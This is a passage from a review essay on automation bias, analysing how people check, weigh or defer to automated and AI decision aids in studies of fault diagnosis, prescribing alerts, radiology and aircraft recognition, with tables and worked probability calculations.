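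How long people look is more informative. In a 2008 study by Schriver and colleagues, also cited by Manzey and colleagues, expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant cues when there was a failure, and greater attention was associated with more accurate decisions. This fits the finding that students who rejected the wrong diagnosis slowed down. The extra attention may not have caused the better decisions, because people may look longer once they notice that something is wrong.

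People get some evidence without deliberately checking for it. Sarter and Schroeder studied pilots whose aid identified whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, which call for different responses. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. They didn't need to open a display to get this evidence, but inattention could explain the errors, since a busy pilot may not notice an unusual movement or think about what it means. The errors increased more when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. This could mean that a recommendation makes people less attentive to other evidence, or that they give the recommendation more weight.

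To separate inattention, misreading and discounting, an experimenter would have to find out what people had registered before they decided, without prompting them to study every reading more closely. One way would be to stop the simulation just once per participant, at an unpredictable moment between their opening the last reading and the repair order.

### After one failure

Students who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow its wrong advice later. In the second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis at the end (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the beginning (5%).

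The difference is barely statistically significant. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03 from a chi-squared test, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.049. There is also evidence beyond these 11 errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found a similar effect in 2008, when people who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly.

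Checking changed in the same direction. Two groups worked through 20 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. During those faults, students who had seen the early failure opened an average of 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. Students who had seen no failure therefore skipped about three times as much of the necessary check (8.0% against 2.6%). The effect persisted throughout the session.

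The same students' trust in the aid followed a different pattern. They rated it on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Manzey and colleagues placed the question among 18 about the simulation to disguise its purpose. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. Among those who had seen the early failure, trust dropped sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

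Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the trust lost after a single failure. The students kept checking almost everything even as their trust returned, so a student's trust rating was a poor guide to how carefully they would check. The sharp fall in trust at the end also matters for studies that ask about trust only once. In Skitka's flight task, participants gave their opinions of the aid after all its errors, and may have thought quite differently of it while deciding whether to obey it.

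The early failure could have reduced errors by making students open more readings, pay more attention to the readings they opened, or give the aid less weight when it disagreed with the readings. The checking figures support the first explanation. Manzey and colleagues do not report which kinds of error each group made, so we cannot tell how much the other two contributed.

### Attention as a common cause

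Parasuraman and Manzey had already proposed in their 2010 review that complacency and most forms of automation bias both occur because people withdraw attention from a system that seems not to need it. How much they withdraw depends on the person, the situation and the aid. On this view, skipping a reading and opening it without taking it in differ only in degree. Because the proposal covers only "most" forms of automation bias, discounting could still explain others.

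The second experiment also tested how this might develop over time. Each correct diagnosis should increase trust and make checking seem less worthwhile. If people then check less and nothing goes wrong, they learn that skipping checks is safe and skip more of them. A failure should interrupt this process and have a much larger effect than a single success.

The results support the part about failures better than the part about success. If a long run of correct diagnoses makes people careless, more students should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Among students who had seen no early failure, six of 22 followed it after five correct diagnoses and three of 22 after 20. These groups are too small to show that longer experience helps, but there is no sign that it does harm. The share of necessary readings that students opened also did not fall significantly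 over the session.

Manzey and colleagues point out that a few hours in a laboratory may not be enough to show what happens to operators over months or years. This is a reasonable defence, so the idea that operators grow careless through success still needs a proper test.

The evidence on effort fits the attentional account better. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary check for the simplest faults, 93.1% for medium ones and 91.1% for the hardest. With the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out repairs itself completed significantly fewer steps than the others. Most of them opened the readings but left out the test actions. They also ordered the right repair faster, in about 21 seconds compared with 28 for the other aided groups, although all three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses.

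Even so, most people who neglected part of the check did not make an error. Manzey and colleagues found that almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail skipped some of it, but only nine of the 44 followed the wrong diagnosis. They take this as a sign that some people are more prone to automation bias than others. Chance must also play a part, because a student who skips one reading in 12 will often still open the ones that matter when the aid is wrong.

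### Checking a drug reference

A larger set of errors comes from medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed how 120 Australian medical students used a simulated electronic prescribing system. Each student read short patient histories and prescribed from lists of three or eight medicines. One medicine in each list was dangerous for the patient, for example because of an allergy or another condition, and the student was supposed to leave it out.

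In some scenarios the system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one, so students could make one omission error and one commission error. In the rest it gave no warnings, and the students knew it was off. They could always open a standard drug reference in the same program. The experimenters had told them that the warnings could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two conflicted. A log recorded which entries they opened and for how long.

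The students followed 147 of the 227 false warnings. They followed 83% of them when they had not opened the reference for the medicine, and still followed 46% when they had. The next table compares these errors with those reported by Manzey and colleagues.

| Error | Number of errors | Errors after opening the necessary information |
|---|---|---|
| Following a wrong diagnosis, Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 | 11 (61%) |
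| Following a wrong diagnosis, Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 11 | 5 (45%) |
| Following a false warning, Lyell and colleagues | 147 | 51 (35%) |
| Missing a dangerous medicine when the system gave no warning of it, Lyell and colleagues | 185 | 17 (9%) |
| Missing a dangerous medicine with the system off, Lyell and colleagues | 113 | 40 (35%) |

The two sets of figures measure checking differently. In the space capsule study, a full check meant opening every reading needed to settle the diagnosis. In the prescribing study, it meant opening the right entry in the reference, which is a page of text rather than a number. A student could open the entry and miss the relevant sentence, or read the sentence and fail to connect it with the patient's history. Rejecting a false warning could be even harder, because the student had to be satisfied that nothing in the entry supported it.

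When the system was off, students had no automated source to defer to, but they still missed the danger 40 of the 113 times they opened the right entry (35%). When the system was on but failed to warn them, they missed it 17 of 37 times (46%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of what looks like discounting in the log is therefore probably ordinary difficulty in finding and using information.

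The system had a clearer effect on whether students opened the reference at all. They opened the entry for the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios when the system was off, but in only 15% when it was on and failed to warn them. They missed the danger in 47% of scenarios with the system off and in 77% when it was on and failed to warn them.

Less use of the reference explains only part of this increase. If students with the faulty system had opened the right entry 47% of the time, and their error rates with and without opening it had stayed the same, they would still have missed the danger in about 65% of scenarios. Most of the remaining increase comes from students who never opened the entry. With the system off, 57% of them missed the danger, compared with 83% when the system was on and silent. Some students may have recognised a danger from their own knowledge when working alone, but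 thought less about the patient when they expected a warning. The calculation is rough because students who already suspect a medicine are more likely to look it up.

In scenarios where students opened at least one reference entry, those who followed a false warning also spent less of their time on the reference, an estimated 23.6% compared with 29.7% for those who rejected the warning. Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors. They are probably right about checking in general, but this difference could also have arisen because students who found a contradiction kept reading to confirm it.

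Unlike participants in the flight and space capsule tasks, these students had no second task and no imposed time limit. Competing work can make people check less, but it isn't necessary for automation bias. Lyell and colleagues attribute the errors to people being "cognitive misers", who prefer an adequate answer that takes little thought to a better one that takes more.

Their measurements of mental effort support this explanation for omission errors but not for commission errors. Students who missed a dangerous medicine reported less mental effort than those who caught it, but students who followed a false warning reported about as much as those who rejected it. If the second group had stopped paying attention, they should have reported less effort too. Some of them may have read the reference, considered the conflict and left the medicine out because they thought giving a harmful drug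 was worse than withholding a safe one. Others may have believed the warning over the reference, despite the experimenters' instructions. We can't tell caution from discounting using the log, because it records what the students opened but not how likely they thought the warning was to be right.

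## How much weight people give advice and other evidence when both are in view

Researchers can measure how much weight people give a reading by showing them the evidence and the advice together and working out how far each moves the final judgement. Most such studies find that people give an aid's advice too little weight. The clearest exception is an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists who could see the mammogram throughout. Hardly any of the studies include a gauge, so their relevance to the discounting hypothesis depends on how closely a colleague's opinion, an X-ray or a person's own eyesight resembles one.

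### Estimating a weight

The simplest method is the one Prahl used for advice, which measures how far a person's first judgement moves towards the advice. To test discounting this way, an experimenter would have to show participants the gauge and ask how likely a pump failure is, then show them the aid's report and ask again. Some participants would have to see the aid's report first, because people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. If participants only chose between two answers, the experimenter would miss any shift that didn't change their choice, such as from 90% sure to 60% sure.

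Regression does not need a first judgement. The experimenter varies both sources over many cases and fits an equation that predicts the person's judgement from each of them:

judgement = b × (evidence from the aid) + d × (evidence from the gauge)

The judgement and the evidence are both measured on the weight formula's logarithmic scale. A neutral person has b and d both equal to 1. If b is 1 and d is 0.5, the person gives the gauge half the weight it deserves. If both are 0.5, the person is less sure than they should be but always favours the same side as a neutral person, so their choices alone would look perfect. The method only works if the sources disagree often enough, because if they always agree, we can't determine which one the person is using with any equation.

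When researchers know only whether people answered correctly, they can compare people's accuracy with the best achievable from the same information. In signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise, each source has a sensitivity, which is the difference between its average readings with and without a fault, divided by the random variation in its readings.

Suppose an aid has a sensitivity of 1, a gauge has a sensitivity of 2, and their random errors are independent. If both are scaled so that their random variation is 1, the best way to combine them is to multiply each reading by its source's sensitivity and add the results. A fault then raises the total by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the total's random variation is √(1² + 2²) = √5. The combined sensitivity is 5/√5 = √5, or about 2.24.

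| Weight on the aid and the gauge | Combined sensitivity | Correct answers, if half the cases are faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 (the best possible) | 2.24 | 86.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 2.12 | 85.6% |
| Gauge only | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 1.79 | 81.4% |
| Aid only | 1.00 | 69.1% |

A person who weights the gauge and the aid equally gives the gauge half the weight it should have relative to the aid, but gets only about one more answer in 80 wrong. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect a moderate discount. It also cannot show which source the person undervalues, because someone who neglects the aid by giving the gauge seven times the aid's weight gets the same score, 2.12.

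### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results that look most like discounting. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram was shown with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

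A mammogram is more like an instrument reading than most of the evidence in this research, because it leaves the interpretation to the person reading it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, distinguishes conventional instruments from AI systems on the same basis. The radiologists could also see the mammogram without having to open anything. Yet when the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5%.

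These figures overstate the harm of incorrect AI suggestions, because the comparison is with mammograms that had correct ones. No radiologist rated mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the help radiologists got when the AI was right.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose a reader adopts the suggestion on a certain share of mammograms, whatever the image shows, and judges the rest alone. The adopted ratings are right only when the suggestion is right, and accuracy on the rest is the same either way, so the difference between the two scores is the share adopted. For inexperienced readers, that is 79.7% minus 19.8%, or about 60%. The 19.8% they got right when the suggestion was wrong came from the 40.1% they judged alone, which implies they were right on about 49% of those.

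| Readers | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Implied share adopted | Implied accuracy alone | Overall score on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% | 71% |

The first two columns of results are from Dratsch and colleagues. The other columns follow from the model, assuming that the percentages from Dratsch and colleagues apply to the 40 later mammograms and that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

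A reader who always accepted the AI's suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms. The less experienced readers would therefore have done better by deferring to the AI more often, even though its wrong suggestions misled them badly. They also had good reason to trust it, since it had been right on all of the first ten. Reasonable deference under uncertainty explains these readers' errors without any discounting.

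The very experienced readers' results are harder to explain. If they judged correctly about 72% of the time alone, the AI was no better than they were, yet wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy to 45.5%. They may have given their own reading of the image too little weight. They may also have thought, after ten correct suggestions in a row, that the AI was right 90% of the time, which would have made deferring seem sensible. Distinguishing these explanations would require each reader's estimate of the AI's accuracy and their rating of each mammogram before they saw the suggestion.

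Some radiologists may not have seen what was in the image. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes Dratsch and colleagues' worry that radiologists who come to trust an AI will "stop critically engaging with the AI results". That would be closer to failing to check than to discounting. Because a radiologist has to search the image, a tumour can go unnoticed even when the mammogram is in full view.

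Eye tracking supports this explanation for missed cancers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. The AI's all-clear seems to have made them search less, although they may also have looked away sooner because they had already decided to accept it.

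False alarms are different, because the AI marks a spot and the reader examines it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings of brain scans with and without AI, so it has the unaided baseline that the mammography experiment lacked. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless features, such as a natural widening where one artery branches from another. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Judging by the numbers, each group had only three readers, so one unusual person could have greatly affected the results.

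Readers probably didn't make these errors because they failed to look. But an ambiguous bulge might look more like an aneurysm once an AI has marked it. A reader who saw it that way would have misread the evidence in the AI's favour, as the operator Carol did, rather than discounted it. An experimenter could test for this by asking readers to measure or describe the bulge as well as rate it. If the AI's mark changed their descriptions, it would have changed how they read the evidence. If they still described a harmless widening but rated it as suspicious, they would have deferred to the AI or discounted what they saw.

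Experience also mattered in a simulation with trainee radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases, while advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging stayed just as accurate. The early-stage residents found the task difficult even with correct AI output, choosing the right BI-RADS category in only 44% of malignant cases.

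Reasonable deference predicts this pattern, because people who cannot read an image well have little evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's advice. Altered readings would also be more common among beginners, because their first impressions are less secure. The discounting hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect this pattern. If people devalued evidence just because the competing source was automated, specialists should do it too, but in these studies they did it much less or not at all.

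### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

The best evidence against a general tendency to overweight automation also comes from radiology, in an experiment that estimated a separate weight for each source. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and give the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

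The radiologists learned how accurate the AI had been in earlier research, saw its output for 50 example patients, and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

Estimating the weights required knowing what a radiologist would have thought of the same patient without the AI. In one part of the study, 33 radiologists read each of 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Memory does not seem to have distorted the results in the first part, because radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

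Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form as the one for the aid and the gauge, with the radiologist's own information in place of the gauge. In the model that fitted best, the weight on the radiologists' own information was close to 1, and the weight on the AI was lower. The radiologists underweighted the AI and gave their own information roughly the right weight, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect".

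The radiologists had little reason to neglect the AI, which was more accurate than 78% of them. It scored 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of giving a higher probability to a patient with the abnormality than to one without it, while guessing would score 0.5. The best combination of the AI's predictions and a radiologist's own assessments would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to those predictions, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average.

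Underweighting cannot be the whole reason, because people who underweight good advice should still improve a little. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If the scores follow the usual normal distributions, 0.85 corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.47 and 0.88 to 1.66, so the radiologists' information added only as much as an independent source with a sensitivity of about 0.78, which would score 0.71 by itself. The AI's prediction already contained anything else they knew.

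People can underweight an AI's prediction and still follow it too far. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray and estimates a 10% chance that he has it. The AI, responding to the same shadow, estimates 50%. Going from the overall rate of 20% to 50% quadruples the odds, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the radiologist treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight, she multiplies her own odds of 1:9 by four and gets 31%. If she gives it half weight, she multiplies them by two and gets 18%. But if the AI's prediction reflects only the shadow, which she has already judged correctly, she should have stayed at 10%.

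This fits the pattern of errors that Agarwal and colleagues found. The AI made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain and when they had been confident that a condition was absent. It helped when it predicted an absence with high confidence and when the radiologists were unsure. Across all patients, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In some cases, a radiologist abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and an observer might well have called that discounting.

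The clinical history included vital signs and laboratory results, which are instrument readings that the doctor has to interpret, so part of the experiment indirectly tests the discounting hypothesis. Seeing the history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the panel's judgement. If seeing an AI's output led radiologists to discount those readings, the history should have helped less when the AI was present. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in how much it helped. This test is weak because the benefit of the history was so small that even a large drop in the weight radiologists gave it could have gone undetected. The history also contained the treating doctor's notes, and the researchers did not arrange for the laboratory results to contradict the AI.

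The weights do not show why the radiologists undervalued the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated their beliefs badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. Only 16% of those who answered the final survey thought it was inaccurate, so open distrust was not common. Outside radiology, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also finds automation neglect in its separate experiment on AI recommendations, and participants in Zonca and colleagues' moving-dots task also gave too much weight to their own judgement.

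*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines ordinary clinical use of an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Radiologists accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. The students in Skitka's car and nuclear stories did the reverse, leaning towards whichever source reported a problem. The radiologists' behaviour may be reasonable, since a negative result is usually right when a condition is uncommon. But a single weight for an aid can be misleading, because a person may give too little weight to its positive results and too much to its negative ones.

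Disagreement between the radiologists and the AI fell sharply and then levelled off. The radiologists may have been learning when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning it, and the study's own interpretation is consistent with both.

### When a person and a machine give conflicting advice

In all these experiments, people weigh an aid's advice against their own judgement, and most favour their own. Skitka's question was about two outside sources, an automated aid and an instrument. Several studies have compared an automated adviser with a human one, which removes the preference for one's own opinion, but the second source is then a person rather than an instrument.

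*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, comes closest to the layout of Skitka's stories. Participants screened X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They made little use of either. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the aid more than the human shifted their reliance towards the aid during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance.

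Liking an aid is not evidence that it is accurate, so if people gave it more weight because they liked it, they could undervalue whatever contradicted it. But the human adviser was also interpreting the X-ray, so even a strong preference for the aid would only have shown that people preferred one interpretation to another. A participant could favour the aid over the human adviser and still trust a gauge more than either.

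Changing only the label on the advice gives a cleaner comparison. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), whose own experiments are on AI agents rather than people, describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. The errors therefore seem to come from seeing a wrong interpretation, not from its being automated. The same paper cites Madhavan and Wiegmann, who found that people penalised machine experts more heavily than human ones for identical error rates. People may therefore judge an aid more harshly for being a machine once its mistakes are visible.

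Neither result shows what would happen if the source were labeled as an instrument, because people may find any opinion, whether from a doctor or an AI, easier to use than a reading.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's public-sector experiments, in which participants followed an algorithm no more than a human expert, have the same limitation. Their finding about ethnic minorities suggests selective adherence, their term for following an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype or existing belief. Someone who does this may give too little weight to evidence that contradicts the advice, but for a reason unrelated to automation.

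In a study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 260 participants could compare an algorithm's scores for job applicants with the applicants' qualifications and change the scores. The scores were either fair or biased against some applicants. About 60% of those who saw the biased scores did not notice the bias, even when the researchers asked about it explicitly. Yet participants as a group made more changes to the biased scores than to the fair ones.

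Anyone can read the written qualifications in an application, so they resemble a gauge more closely than a colleague's opinion does. The extra changes suggest that at least some participants used the qualifications to correct the algorithm. These participants may mostly have been the roughly 40% who noticed the bias, because Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach found that people who relied less on the algorithm were more likely to notice it. The study had no human source for comparison and did not estimate how much a neutral person would have changed the scores, so it cannot show whether participants gave the qualifications their full weight.

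### Cadets and the public

In the largest of the recent comparisons, people had to weigh advice against what they had just seen. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same aircraft-recognition task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and to 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received an identification from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

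| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer, fully tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of adopting a wrong AI identification | 8.3% | 18.2% |

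The rates of change come from the paper's text and are about half those in its descriptive statistics, which are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public overall. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

Neither the cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when they thought the adviser had been fully tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. How reliable the source seemed therefore mattered more to the cadets than whether it was a machine. Similarly, in Skitka's scenarios, the stated percentages had much more influence than the type of source.

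Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject correct AI advice ("algorithm aversion", about 45% in each group) than to accept wrong advice ("automation bias", 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for the cadets). This conclusion is doubtful. They say they analysed only trials from the five easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people in five rounds, with AI advice in 45% of them, would give about 1,580 trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed, and they analysed 1,592. The figures for the cadets match in the same way. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and to count people who were right from the start, and had no reason to change their answer, as rejecting correct advice.

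The difference in following wrong advice is better supported, because Kahn and colleagues also analysed the easier trials with wrong AI advice separately. The estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% come from that analysis, which adjusts for age, sex, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including the teaching on AI that all cadets receive, may explain the difference.

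Skill could also explain this result. Someone who identifies aircraft correctly 77% of the time has better evidence against a wrong identification than someone who is little better than guessing, and should change their answer less often. Five practice trials measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for practice scores would not fully remove its effect. The surveys also took place at different times, the public's in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI.

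The same problem limits what any study of this kind can show about instruments. When the competing evidence is a person's own perception, its reliability varies from person to person, and each person has to guess at it. A flow gauge that is right 90% of the time is equally reliable for everyone who can read it. If two operators both see that the gauge shows normal flow and know its record, better eyesight doesn't explain why one gives the reading much less weight than the other does when a computer disagrees.

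## How the visibility of evidence and of the aid's errors affects trust

In Skitka's scenarios, students could see both what the gauges showed and how often each source was right, and most of them followed the more reliable source. People who have only one of these pieces of information often do worse. In some experiments, but not in others, people followed wrong advice less when they were warned that the aid makes mistakes. Many people follow an aid's advice even when the evidence contradicting it is displayed right beside it.

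### Stated trust and actual reliance

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on an aid and how reliable the aid is. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what the person does, so the two can differ. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that reliance also depends on how risky the decision is and how well the person can do the task alone.

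Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, each between two options, and 80 are right. Three operators correctly say that the aid is right about 80% of the time.

| What the operator does | Right advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects one recommendation in five at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
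| Checks the evidence, with a few mistakes | 76 | 5 | 91 |

All three operators state perfectly calibrated trust. The second and third also follow the aid about as often as it is right, but only the third knows when to reject its advice. A change in display or training makes reliance more accurate if people accept wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice much more often. If they accept both less often, their reliance may be lower without being more accurate.

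Participants in the flight task underestimated the aid's reliability and still relied on it too much. Persuading them that the aid was even less reliable would have made their stated trust less accurate, though it might have led them to check more.

### Knowing the error rate and seeing the error

An operator who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time, but has no other evidence, can't tell which of its recommendations are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, her best policy is to follow the aid every time. Learning that the true figure is 70% would not change that policy. Knowing the error rate can improve her decisions only if one kind of mistake is worse than the other or if it leads her to look for other evidence.

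When an operator sees a gauge contradict the aid, he knows that one of them is wrong this time. If he knows nothing about the past accuracy of either, he has no good way to choose between them.

Skitka's scenarios gave students both the contradicting reading and the knowledge of which source to believe, so their sensible choices do not show which piece of information they needed. In the flight task, participants knew that the gauges were always accurate but had to find the contradicting reading themselves. They obeyed most of the wrong instructions, so knowing which source to believe was not enough.

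### What people look at

Tatasciore and colleagues describe theories of monitoring in which people look at information more often, and process it more deeply, when they expect it to help with the task. An aid makes looking at a gauge seem less useful, because the gauge usually only confirms what the aid has already indicated. Salience and effort also affect what people look at. People notice a flashing message without deciding to look, but they click to see a hidden reading only if it seems worth the effort.

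Making the gauge brighter or moving it closer would make it easier to notice and read, but would not change how often it shows something new. Operators might look at it more at first, then learn to ignore it if it nearly always agrees with the aid.

People can also follow a display over contrary evidence that takes no effort to get. In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 icing study, pilots followed wrong advice even though it conflicted with how the aircraft felt. Manzey and colleagues report that pilots with a correct aid made considerably more right decisions than pilots without one, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than those without one. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended a response, perhaps because pilots can act on a recommendation directly but have to interpret a change in handling.

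Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in a 2007 study of military command decisions. Wrong advice was most harmful when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one.

More automation doesn't always reduce checking, however. In a 2002 study by Lorenz and colleagues, one aid recommended repairs and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto came with a fixed interval for deciding, so less time pressure may explain the extra checking. If so, giving operators protected time to check could help more than making gauges more visible.

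Cues that point to a location can also take attention away from the rest of a scene. Yeh and Wickens (2001) asked people to find targets in simulated terrain using a display that could mark a target's location. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable, so people adjusted their attention to the cues' reliability. More realistic imagery increased reliance on the cues when they were reliable, although realism does not indicate whether a cue is right.

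### Showing how the aid reached its advice

Designers can also show the reasoning behind a recommendation, which researchers call transparency. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, how much each of these mattered for the mission, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

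The screen always showed everything students needed to check the advice. In the low-transparency half of the missions, the aid showed only how much importance it gave each factor. In the other half, graphs also showed its calculations and the conditions it had included. If the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

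| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Rating of trust, out of 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

(One table in the paper gives the two acceptance rates the other way round, but the text and a more detailed table support the order here.)

Transparency made students' reliance more accurate, raising correct decisions from about 82% to 86%. The whole gain came from students accepting correct advice more often. They still followed more than a quarter of the wrong advice, so transparency did almost nothing to reduce commission errors.

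One reason may be that the graphs showed the aid's interpretation of the evidence without making the evidence easier to see. A student could read the graphs quickly, find that they supported the recommendation, and never compare them with the map. The faster decisions fit this explanation, although students would also decide faster if the graphs saved them arithmetic.

Other results on transparency are mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent aid accepted more wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. In another experiment, by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned before each set of missions how reliable the aid would be. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. This suggests that knowing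 an aid's error rate can give people a reason to use the evidence available to them.

### Showing how confident the aid is

Unlike an overall error rate, a confidence rating for each recommendation shows which ones are more likely to be wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues showed 67 of their students such ratings. Each recommendation was labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The ratings were accurate.

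The students relied on the aid less when its confidence rating was lower. They accepted 91% of its right advice and 36% of its wrong advice when it was rated highly confident, and 87% and 26% when it was rated somewhat confident. But they did not get better at telling right advice from wrong, and overall they did no better than the 64 students who saw no ratings.

This is weaker evidence against confidence ratings than it seems, because the ratings could add little. The students could already tell right from wrong advice with a signal detection sensitivity of about 2. If the random errors in their judgements follow a normal distribution, their best possible decisions would be right 87.3% of the time without the ratings and 88.8% with them. A student who used the ratings perfectly would also accept more of the wrong advice that came with high confidence, about 54% of it, because wrong advice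 with that rating is rare.

McGuirl and Sarter had earlier given pilots a graph of an icing aid's current confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many said they always disagreed with the aid when its confidence was low, even though its advice was sometimes right. In the vehicle task, the same strategy would have been wrong on 60% of the missions where the aid was somewhat confident.

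### Telling people about the aid's errors

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether people use an aid better when they know its false-alarm rate. Seventy adults searched sonar images for naval mines, half of which contained one. In some blocks, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but made different mistakes:

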